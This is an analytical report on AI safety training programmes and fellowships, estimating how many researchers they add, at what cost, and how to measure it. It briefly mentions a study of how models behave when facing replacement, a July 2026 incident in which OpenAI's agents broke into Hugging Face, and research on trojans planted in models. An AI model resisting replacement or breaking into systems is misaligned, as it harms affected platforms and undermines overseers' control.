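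The researchers looked up 101 people from three online camps and checked whether they had published on AI or AI safety, leaving out papers that came from the camp project itself. Twenty-one people had published on these subjects only after the camp. The researchers then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction.

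A survey gave a wider range of answers. Twenty-four people replied, about a tenth of all participants, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The four are 16.7 percent of those who replied, but only 1.6 percent of all participants if the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, was one person who called the camp pivotal.

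Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5 to 10 percent, and thought there was a 70 percent chance that the rate for future camps would fall in that range. They expected a camp to have about 100 participants and cost between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Their main estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher pairs the lower budget with the lower rate and the higher budget with the higher rate. If spending more on a camp doesn't raise the rate, the range is $6,000 to $60,000.

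Even the top of that range is far below the cost of a PhD fellowship. But the camp pays only for the first step, and a university, company or foundation still has to pay for a new researcher's training and work. The estimate also treats everyone who stays in the field as equally valuable, because the researchers who made it had no good way to judge the quality of each person's work.

The method is better at finding people who are new to AI research than AI researchers who are new to safety, so it can miss machine learning students who took up safety after the camp. A PhD student who had already published on computer vision, for example, would not be among the 21 people or the eight, because that work counts as publishing on AI. A student with unpublished experience in AI research might be among the 21, but the researchers would have removed that student when they narrowed the count to eight.

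### BlueDot's 105 and 20

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. Its staff evaluated an alignment course from 2022, which some of them had run while working for another organisation. They had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student.

The staff judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. They then searched professional profiles and personal websites and sent a survey in January 2024. By then, 123 were working on safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start. Eighty-five of those 105 had said when they applied that they wanted a career in safety and had some idea how to get one. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans. BlueDot believes most of these 20 would not have been working in safety without the course.

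The figure of 105 is the increase in people working in safety among those who were offered a place. It includes growth from every cause, such as new jobs opening and plans people had already made. The figure of 20 counts only the new arrivals who had not been planning a career in safety when they applied, so it is closer to the number whose plans changed.

Neither figure measures how many people the course added to safety. Some of the 20 would probably have entered safety anyway, since people with no interest in a subject rarely apply for a course on it. Some of the 85 might not have found a way in without the course, however firm their plans. If 60 of the 85 and five of the 20 would have been working in safety by 2024 regardless, the course added 40 people. If all 85 and the same five would have been, it added 15.

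The course cost about £150,000 in total, so the cost per person in safety work depends heavily on how many people the course gets credit for. It is about £1,400 if the course gets credit for all 105, and £7,500 if it gets credit for 20. In the two invented cases, it is about £3,800 or £10,000.

BlueDot also did not know in 2022 who had attended each session or done the reading. Someone who accepted a place, soon stopped attending and later joined a safety organisation would still count among the 105. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested, and that the organisers would therefore never know which later steps the course had caused.

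| | AI Safety Camp | BlueDot alignment course |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the evaluation | Arb Research, paid by the organisers | BlueDot's own staff |
| People followed | 101 participants in three online camps | 342 people offered places in 2022 |
| Broad count | 21 who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 105 more people in full-time safety work |
| Narrow count | 8 of them without earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 20 of them without plans for a safety career |
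| Narrow count as a share of people followed | 7.9 percent | 5.8 percent |

The two narrow shares are similar, but they describe different people. A machine learning student who had never considered safety could be among BlueDot's 20 but not the camp's eight. The eight could include a philosophy student who had wanted to work on alignment for years, whom BlueDot would not count. BlueDot's method is better for judging whether a programme redirects machine learning students, because it starts from what people planned to do. It would be stronger if BlueDot had also checked what happened to the 108 applicants it did not offer a place.

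The results of different programmes also overlap. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The organisers of AI Safety Camp list two Apollo founders among their alumni, and some people told Holton and Yagudin that Apollo was a project with collaborators from the camp. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who added up their results would count Apollo twice.

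### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies now run similar programmes, which can lead directly to a job. The Anthropic Fellows Program started as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows now spend four months on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposes and then shapes with them. Anthropic pays them a stipend and covers about $15,000 of computing a month. More than 65 percent of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35 percent of those from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety.

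Anthropic reports in a job advertisement that more than 40 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. The two figures are compatible, since some people turn down offers and the pages may cover different cohorts. Anthropic also says it supported many other fellows who went to work on safety elsewhere, but it doesn't give a number.

These rates are high, but Anthropic advertises for people who want to move into full-time safety research and would be interested in working there. The fellowship is partly a long job interview. If Anthropic would have filled the same safety posts from its ordinary applicants, the programme has changed who got the jobs and perhaps matched people to them better. It adds researchers if it lets the company hire more of them, or if it finds people whom ordinary recruitment would have missed. It may find such people because Anthropic does not require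 a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning, and has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics.

The publication rate is easier to link to the programme, because fellows did the work while they were there. One project found that a model can pass traits to another through apparently unrelated data, and another tested how 16 models behaved when they faced replacement in simulated companies. Some of this research might have happened anyway, since Anthropic's staff proposed the projects, but the fellows probably allowed the company to do more of it.

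The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is too new to have results. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot for outside researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and a mentor, and OpenAI expects each to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset. They can work remotely or from an office in Berkeley, and they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

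OpenAI's priority subjects include ethics, methods for protecting privacy, and the oversight of AI agents. A privacy researcher could therefore join without changing subject, and a later count of fellows "in safety" would depend heavily on which subjects OpenAI included. The company could make the count more informative by publishing what fellows were working on when they applied.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. One was the Superalignment team, which shared its name with the 2023 grants for graduate students. If the fellowship trains outside safety researchers while OpenAI employs fewer of its own, the total number of safety researchers could stay the same.

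### The audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes audited 17 organisations and schemes that train people for AI safety, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and the Anthropic fellowship. The specialist used AI to search for published results, then checked every figure against the original web page.

| What had been published | Programmes, out of 17 |
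|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats beside the main figure | 2 |

Programmes that mentioned what participants would have done otherwise had relied on asking them. The auditor also found that the best results often appeared in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs, a short research programme in London, said that 90 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. BlueDot now advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Its evaluation of the 2022 course was much more informative.

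The audit covers only what programmes had published. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a co-author of the winter retrospective, replied that the foundation Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS for its own use. These may have been better than anything published, but outsiders cannot check whether they included a comparison group. Kidd also suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside evaluation because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so.

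ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety and was not among the 17, said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment previously used only for a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and the full cost of each outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

Programmes in neighbouring fields have made such comparisons. Impact Academy ran Future Academy, a general programme on doing good through one's career, and surveyed both its fellows and a control group. Ninety-two percent of the fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, but so did 71 percent of the control group. Judged by the fellows alone, the programme would look more than four times as effective as it does from the 21-point difference. Even this difference is uncertain, because the organisers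 thought their control group could have been much more rigorous.

The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, studied public service fellowships by comparing fellows with finalists who did not take part. Afterwards, the finalists were more likely than the fellows to work in education, consulting, law or other private business. Some finalists may have stayed out because they preferred those careers, so the gap could partly reflect what people already wanted. Still, the study shows that researchers can find out where finalists work years later.

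### Speeding up a career and changing it

Kidd objected mainly that the audit judged MATS by the wrong standard. MATS tries to get talented people into safety careers as quickly as possible, including many who would have entered eventually. Kidd had made the same argument in reply to Holton and Yagudin, who treated the number of new researchers as the most important result of AI Safety Camp. Training a safety researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of what they need to know comes from working beside someone experienced. Without MATS, Kidd argued, a junior researcher would have to find a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a potential mentor answered an email.

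Helping people start research sooner is valuable, but adding a researcher who would never have joined is worth much more. Some of the discussion of the camp report used a model that values each year of research 20 percent less than the year before. Under that model, an open-ended career starting now is worth five years of present work, and the same career starting a year later is worth four. Helping one person start a year sooner therefore gains one year of present work, while adding a new researcher gains five. Without the discount, adding one researcher with a 30-year career would be worth as much as helping 30 people start a year sooner.

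Suppose a programme with 100 fellows brings ten new people into the field and helps another 50 start a year sooner. With the discount, the two groups contribute equally, so an evaluation that counted only the ten would miss half of the benefit. Kidd thinks AI may reach human level within a few years. If so, the discount should probably be even steeper, which strengthens the case for helping people start sooner.

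However, the evidence that fellowships help people find safety jobs sooner is weak. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 10 percent of alumni said that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months. But MATS has not published an estimate of how much sooner its alumni found their first safety job.

Quality is even harder to judge. Eight percent of alumni thought MATS had made a publication "much higher" in quality. Mentors in the winter 2023-24 programme judged 77 percent of the scholars they assessed to be capable of a first-author paper at a top conference, but Rocket and colleagues had no ratings of similar people outside MATS. The mentors had also picked these scholars for their ability, so the high ratings partly reflect that selection.

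The auditor answered that speed is at least as easy to test as conversion, because the date of someone's first safety job is usually public. An alumnus who reports that the programme saved them six months is comparing their real career with an imagined one. A comparison group would show how long similar people took to find a job without the programme.

Others in the discussion suggested choosing one intake partly by lottery. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, that a weaker cohort could do lasting harm when time is short, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor replied that a study of past applicants close to the cutoff would avoid these problems, because it would not change who gets a place.

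Someone from ML4Good raised a different objection, that most of a programme's value may come from its best few participants, who are nowhere near the cutoff. In a course for 15 people, the top three might achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor thought this made the results at the cutoff more important, since the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both arguments are plausible. Even if excellent applicants need a programme less, a small effect on someone who goes on to found an organisation could be worth more than a large effect on an average fellow.

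MATS's records suggest that its organisers can't identify the best future researchers very reliably. MATS found that information in the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. That share is low partly because mentors rated only admitted applicants, who were similar to one another. Even so, some of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list could easily have done as well as those who received offers.

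Some rejected applicants also apply again. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Any comparison would have to account for people accepted on a later attempt, since they count as rejected in one year and as fellows in another. If most rejected applicants reach safety work a year or two after those accepted the first time, MATS is mainly speeding up careers, as Kidd says. But the programme also determines who enters the field if many of them never reach it.

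## What else drew machine learning students to safety

Safety fellowships expanded while AI systems became far more capable, AI companies hired safety researchers, and the public began to worry about AI. A student who moved into safety in 2024 could have been responding to any of these changes, so funders can't simply credit fellowships with the field's growth.

### How fast the field has grown

According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. These totals include people in policy and other non-research jobs. Technical research accounted for about 600 full-time posts in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. The technical figure is the sum of estimated staff at about 70 organisations and university groups, so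 it misses academics who work on safety but call it something else.

More recent figures are vaguer. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (April 2026), Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, put the number of researchers at "a few thousand" without saying who counts as one. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time safety roles. That would be most of the field as it stood in 2025, so the BlueDot figure and the 2025 count probably define a safety role differently.

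Conference papers provide a more consistent record. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, from its title and abstract. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did much the same for ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, then dropped papers in which safety was only a minor topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only papers on generative AI and uses a broader category, "safety & reliability".

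| Source | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share of papers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 at three conferences | Research on advanced AI and misalignment | 0.3 in 2019, 8.3 in 2026 before NeurIPS |
| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 0.5 in 2020, 6.4 in 2025 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 4,412 on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including testing and governance | 13.9 in universities, 20.0 in companies |

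The conference counts leave out research on the reliability of ordinary, narrower systems, so counting all robustness work would give a higher share. The counts also rely on abstracts, so some of the growth could come from researchers relabelling familiar work.

Silva's count rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. By then Open Philanthropy had chosen its last class of PhD fellows, and the Future of Life Institute was adding two a year. Together, the two programmes had supported 50 students by 2025. Even if each student had published two safety papers at Silva's ten conferences that year, they would have produced only about 8 percent of the 1,282 papers Silva counted.

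Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in five of nine papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954, or about 16 percent, in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion.

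However, the search misses indirect influence. For example, a professor who once held a safety fellowship has no reason to thank its funder in a student's paper years later. The search also covers only papers at the main conferences, while people from short research fellowships often publish in workshops or online. The dedicated safety organisations are therefore responsible for more than 16 percent of safety research in the wider sense, but nobody knows how much more.

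### What people in the field credit

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what led them into this kind of work. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that ran the surveys, has published the most common answers from 329 people in 2023. Respondents listed, in their own words, the four most important influences on their careers.

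A quarter named a university group, and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours. Conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, came next with 12 percent, and 11 percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of alignment research. Six people, or 2 percent, named MATS.

The published list includes no PhD fellowships. Its least common entries have five mentions each, though, so it might leave out a fellowship that three or four people named. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy, and they could have meant a fellowship, another grant or a job there.

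PhD fellowships could hardly have scored well, because Open Philanthropy had funded only 41 students. The list counts the respondents each programme influenced, not how much it did for each participant. If university groups had 10,000 members and MATS had 150 alumni, for example, the groups' 82 mentions and MATS's six would give MATS about five times as many mentions per person. The real membership of the groups is unknown, so the survey doesn't show which kind of programme is more effective.

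The survey also can't show how many people joined a university group and then went to work on something else, because Coefficient Giving chose respondents partly for how their careers had turned out. The respondents included policy staff and people who run training programmes, so their answers may not apply to machine learning students. The survey predates most of the growth in safety papers, so it provides little evidence about people who entered the field in 2024 or later.

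The foundation was also assessing its own grants. Sixty percent of respondents named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours, which was the second most common answer, uses this result to argue that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. It also attributes some of the growth to advanced language models.

The career stories that Bergal collected separately are more informative about timing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research received a copy of the book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He later started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a grant, then paused the PhD to join MATS. He was already committed to safety by the time he could have received a PhD fellowship, whereas the grant and MATS came when he was deciding how to start. Someone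 like this could truthfully name a book, a grant and a programme as major influences, even if the book alone would eventually have led him into the field.

### Jobs and pay

AI companies now offer students a well-paid way to work on safety. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary of the programme. The fellowship lasts only four months, but over a full year that rate would come to about $200,000, five times the most a Buterin fellow can receive. A student who expects such pay after graduating has a reason to choose safety regardless of who funds their PhD.

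Safety jobs at AI companies are still scarce. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people doing them might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. But students choose their topics years before they know whether they will get a job, so a few hundred jobs could influence the plans of many more students than will get one.

Pay also draws students away from safety. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies can offer millions of dollars to people who speed up AI progress, which safety organisations can't match. Money may move a student towards safety if the alternative is a low-paid academic subject, but away from it if the alternative is making models more capable. There appears to be no study of how openings for safety researchers affect the topics of machine learning PhDs, so the overall effect is uncertain.

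### Supervisors

No survey seems to have asked machine learning PhD students why they chose their topics, though one would help separate these influences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 recent AI PhD graduates about their career preferences rather than their choice of topic. Nature Portfolio (2025) asked 568 students in the United States, across all fields, why they had enrolled in a PhD. Seventy-six percent wanted to continue in research, and 61 percent had a personal interest in their subject, but that interest could have come from almost any source.

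Supervisors probably influence whether students take up safety research. *Rethinking How We Discuss the Guidance of Student Researchers in Computing* (2025) describes computing as a field in which students and faculty usually do research and write papers together. Faculty benefit from both the research and the student's education, and these aims can conflict. A supervisor who publishes on safety can give a student a project, a co-author and contacts, which students with other supervisors have to find elsewhere.

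The closest statistical evidence suggests that students also follow changes in the wider field. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) studied researchers who wrote at least three papers on language processing as first author. Among 1,228 PhD students, later cohorts were less likely to publish their first such paper at a language-processing conference. The decline barely changed after adjusting for how much each student's adviser had worked on language processing.

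Two things limit what we can conclude about safety from this. The researchers found publication records for the advisers of only 31 percent of the students, so the adjustment was incomplete. Choosing another conference is also much easier than choosing another subject, because it doesn't require new skills or a new project.

Safety research has become easier to fit into an ordinary academic career. In Silva's data, 97 percent of safety papers appeared at the main machine learning and language-processing conferences. A student who takes up safety can therefore publish at conferences that future employers already respect. This reduces, for every student in the field, the career risk that flexible funding is supposed to cover.

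Earlier fellowships helped produce some of these supervisors, though. Aditi Raghunathan, Zhijing Jin and Stephen Casper all held safety or AI fellowships and are now professors. If their students choose safety because of them, the funders of those fellowships may deserve some of the credit.

### Access to computing and models

Most academics can't train the largest models. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics who work on AI, most of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. The US government's pilot programme for sharing AI computing has supported about 900 research teams and educators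 in two and a half years.

Scarce computing might push students towards safety. A student with four processors can't build a leading model but can study the inner workings of a smaller one that a company has published, or search for inputs that make a commercial one misbehave. Interpretability and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, made up 54 percent of Silva's safety papers. The spread of capable models would have drawn even students with plenty of computing towards safety, by giving them something new to study.

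The little evidence available suggests that computing has a limited influence on the choice of subject. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more computing tended to have more citations and more national funding, but it found no strong link between computing and a paper's research area. Musser and Dunham's *Resource Democratization*, which surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in 2022, found more concern about shortages of talent and data than about computing. Models have grown much larger since then, so the same researchers might answer differently now.

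### Public concern

Many people were worried about AI by the time safety research began to grow quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of the AI researchers they surveyed, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks should have a higher priority.

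Applying to a research programme takes more effort than agreeing with a survey statement. Applications to SPAR, a remote programme that matches people with safety mentors, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, according to Kairos (2026), which runs it. Many applicants said that recent events had prompted their interest. They mentioned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

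This is the clearest sign that something other than funding draws people to safety, because the applicants named the events and the timing fits. It is weaker evidence about research careers. Kairos found that the number of strong applicants had grown less than the total. Kairos was also expanding quickly, which may have made SPAR better known. Some of the 6,000 will lose interest when the news changes.

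Alarm about AI can also draw students away from PhDs. Kairos has seen more people drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to start safety work immediately. It now estimates that its most promising participants begin to contribute within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. A five-year fellowship may have little appeal for a student who thinks the next two years are critical. Fellowships would then attract relatively more students who expect slower progress or want to become professors.

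### Whether there is room for more researchers

Kairos and Constellation expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If all of them were new to safety and stayed, they would outnumber the people 80,000 Hours counted as working full time in the field in 2025.

The 2,000 people in the estimate will not all be new technical researchers looking for work. The estimate covers 20 programmes, including several on policy and some part-time ones such as AI Safety Camp. One person can also be counted more than once, because Kairos and Constellation describe a usual path through BlueDot, SPAR and MATS. But the estimate could also be too low, because they based it partly on trends up to late 2024, before the latest rise in applications. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round of SPAR.

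Experienced researchers who can supervise junior researchers are in much shorter supply than the juniors themselves. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spare couldn't take on many. They looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts.

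*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, also concludes that young researchers are plentiful, while senior researchers and research managers are hard to find. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and several take fewer people than they have room for. The review draws much of its material from MATS and its staff, so it only partly confirms the interviews. It also found no reliable estimate of how many people work full time on AI safety in 2026.

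Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while those for programme managers and similar staff often attract no more than five. They think each extra researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top tenth. They were announcing a programme to train managers and organisers, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage of such staff, but their account fits what employers told MATS Research.

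A shortage of supervisors makes displacement more likely. Suppose safety organisations have 100 junior research posts and 300 qualified candidates, and a new fellowship trains 20 more equally good candidates. On average, about six of the fellows will get posts that would otherwise have gone to other people. The number of junior researchers will still be 100, but an evaluation that followed only the fellows would report six successes.

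Displacement would be lower if the fellowship produced unusually good candidates. According to 80,000 Hours, the best applicant for a safety job is often much better than the second best, and strong candidates tend to get several offers. Hiring a much stronger researcher instead of a weaker one helps the field even if the headcount doesn't change. Filling a vacancy that the organisation would otherwise have left open also helps.

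Displacement also depends on how many unsuccessful candidates leave safety research. Neither the employers' interviews nor the review followed them, so the displaced share in the formula for additional researchers remains a guess.

PhD fellows probably displace fewer people while they are studying, because they bring their own stipend. Most safety papers come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, where the field's shortage of mentors may not apply. But a student who joins one of the few well-known alignment groups takes up supervision time that another committed student might have had.

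A PhD could also relieve the shortage in the long run. If one former fellow becomes a supervisor and takes on four students who would otherwise have had no place in safety, the award will have led to more places than it funded. Short research fellowships can get people started sooner, but they take up senior researchers' time now, and employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently.

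The benefit would come slowly, because a student who starts a five-year PhD in 2026 finishes in 2031. The employers interviewed expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and good judgement about what to research to become more valuable. If they are right, a fellowship that helps students develop that judgement will still be useful, but students trained to run experiments will be competing for fewer posts.

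## How many fellows would have done safety work anyway: an estimate and a way to measure it

The cost of adding a safety researcher depends on how many fellows would have done safety research without the award, and so far any figure for that is an assumption. A study of past applicants could measure it, although most programmes are too small to run one alone.

### The cost of an additional researcher

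Open Philanthropy's fellowship cost about $8.7 million for 40 fellows, or $218,000 each. The table applies the formula for additional researchers to those figures, and every share in it is an assumption.

| Assumed share of fellows who do safety research only because of the award | Researchers added, out of 40 fellows | Cost of each, before displacement | Cost of each, if 40 percent displace someone |
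|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 | $2.2 million | $3.6 million |
| 25 percent | 10 | $871,000 | $1.5 million |
| 50 percent | 20 | $436,000 | $726,000 |

A share of 50 percent looks too high, at least for the last class, because nine of its 11 members were already working on safety when they won. For half the class to be additional, the award would have had to bring in both of the others and stop three or four of the nine from leaving. For a share of 10 percent, it would have had to bring in or keep only one person. The true share is probably closer to 10 percent than to 50, but this is a judgement based on a few careers.

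Whether these costs are high depends on what else the money could buy. Holton and Yagudin estimated from grant records that supporting an existing safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At that rate, $436,000 pays for five and a half years of research and $2.2 million pays for 27. If a new researcher works on safety for 15 years at someone else's expense, a fellowship would be a better deal at $436,000 than funding existing researchers, but not at $2.2 million. If the same foundation also has to pay the new researcher's salary, the fellowship is a worse deal at either price.

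### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models in July 2023 that compare student programmes by how much research they add. The unit in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as robustness to hostile inputs. Work on a subject twice as relevant counts double. For each participant, the modellers calculate:

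research years = career weight × ability × sum over 60 years of (time on research × relevance × productivity × discount for later work × chance of still working in AI)

The career weight is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for a PhD student. The benefit of a programme is the number of research years with it minus the number without it.

In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work for 58 years. With the programme they would all study robustness, which has a relevance of 1, and without it they would study something with a relevance of 0. The programme adds 10 × 0.02 × 58 × (1 − 0), or 11.6 research years. If half of the students would have studied robustness anyway, the programme would add 5.8 research years.

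The models include a hypothetical PhD award that costs $250,000 over five years, close to the price of an Open Philanthropy fellowship. It moves a very able student from an irrelevant subject to the study of trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. The modellers put the benefit at 8.7 research years, at a cost of about $29,000 per research year. But they assumed that every fellow switches because of the award. If only one in ten did, each research year would cost about $290,000.

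The example also leaves out the student's work after the PhD. This understates the award's value, because a scientist's work counts ten times as much as a student's in the models. An award that kept someone in safety for a whole career could be worth far more than 8.7 research years.

Guesses about what participants would have done anyway also affect how the programmes compare with each other. Stipends for undergraduate research were estimated to produce 340 research years per $1 million, and a summer course on machine learning safety 19. The course's figure is low partly because the modellers thought it changed the subject of participants' later research relatively little. They took their inputs from surveys of people who run programmes and from the centre's own staff, and called most of these inputs first-pass guesses. The models are useful for finding out which guesses affect the results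 most, but they can't show how many students changed their research direction.

### If the award speeds up or improves the work

A fellow who would have done safety research anyway may still do more of it, or start sooner. The models discount later research by 20 percent a year, the same rate used in the discussion of AI Safety Camp, partly because early work can shape a field while it is small. At that rate, an added researcher is worth five years of work done now.

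A student might plan to work on safety after graduating but spend a five-year PhD on computer vision because a grant pays for it. A fellowship lets the student start on safety immediately. With the 20 percent discount, the five extra years of safety work are worth 3.4 years of present work, about two-thirds of the value of adding a researcher who would never have entered the field. But if a student's research is worth only a tenth of a scientist's, as in the models, the extra years are worth 0.34 years, about a sixth of the value of an added researcher under the same assumption. So if PhD students do important safety work, it matters much less whether fellows would have entered the field eventually.

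Fellowships could matter as much by improving fellows' work as by helping them start earlier. NSF fellows published about 11 percent more than similar applicants who received honorable mentions. Suppose that four of Open Philanthropy's 40 fellows would not have done safety research without the fellowship, and that the other 36 would have done it anyway but produce 11 percent more because of the fellowship. The extra output equals the work of about four more people, so counting it lowers the cost per added researcher from $2.2 million to $1.1 million. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the gain lasts a whole career and that more papers mean more useful research.

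Finishing the degree sooner is worth less. The most favourable estimate for the NSF award is that fellows graduate seven weeks earlier. If all 40 fellows did so, the combined gain would be worth about as much as one additional researcher.

### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

To measure the share of additional researchers, a funder would need to follow applicants on both sides of the cutoff. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) lists what researchers should decide before such a study: whom to include, which groups to compare, what outcome to measure, how to summarise the difference, and how to handle events that complicate the comparison, such as an applicant winning money from another funder. Choosing the outcome in advance prevents a programme from trying several definitions of "working in AI safety" and reporting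 the most flattering one.

For a PhD fellowship, the main outcome could be whether an applicant is doing safety research three years after the fellowship decision, and again two years after the degree. Researchers could check this for most people without a survey, using personal websites, employers' staff pages and lists of papers. The people who classify the jobs should not know who won the fellowship. They will sometimes have to record "unknown", since an AI company may describe a safety researcher only as a member of technical staff. The study could then report the result twice, once counting all the unknown cases as safety researchers and once counting none of them.

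The blind ratings that could detect relabelled research would also show whether fellows changed topic. To cover more applicants, raters could score abstracts from before and after the award and check only some against the methods and results. Scores would range from 0, for no connection with safety, to 4, for work directly on a safety problem. If the average score rose from 1.5 to 2.7 among fellows and from 1.4 to 2.2 among near-miss applicants, the award would have added 0.4 points. The other 0.8 points would reflect whatever was drawing both groups towards safety.

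If new PhD students have no earlier papers, their application statements would have to serve as the starting point. Both groups wrote those statements to impress the same funder, so any exaggeration should be similar.

Discouragement after a rejection could still inflate the result, and the comparison can't detect displacement. To measure displacement, researchers could ask employers, soon after they hire a fellow, whom they would have chosen instead, and then find out whether that person stayed in safety.

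### How many people the study would need

Chance alone can produce a large gap between two small groups. When the groups are the same size, the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is roughly:

gap = 2.8 × √(2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) ÷ people in each group)

The base rate is the share of near-miss applicants who do safety research. With 40 people in each group and a base rate of 50 percent, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect is 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 40), or 31 percentage points. The factor of 2.8 is chosen so that the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size and at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

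| People in each group | Gap detected with 80 percent probability (points) | Gap detected with 90 percent probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 | 36 |
| 100 | 20 | 23 |
| 400 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 6 |

Stafford and colleagues recommend a probability of at least 90 percent where feasible. A strict regression discontinuity would need more people than the table shows, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with applicants' scores on each side of the cutoff.

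Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have funded 53 different PhD fellows between them. If a study compared these fellows with an equal number of near-miss applicants, the smallest gap it could detect in the share working on safety would be about 27 percentage points. Following four near-miss applicants for each fellow would reduce this to about 22 points, but no number of extra applicants could bring it below 19. If the awards had raised the share by ten points, adding about five safety researchers, the study would probably not detect it.

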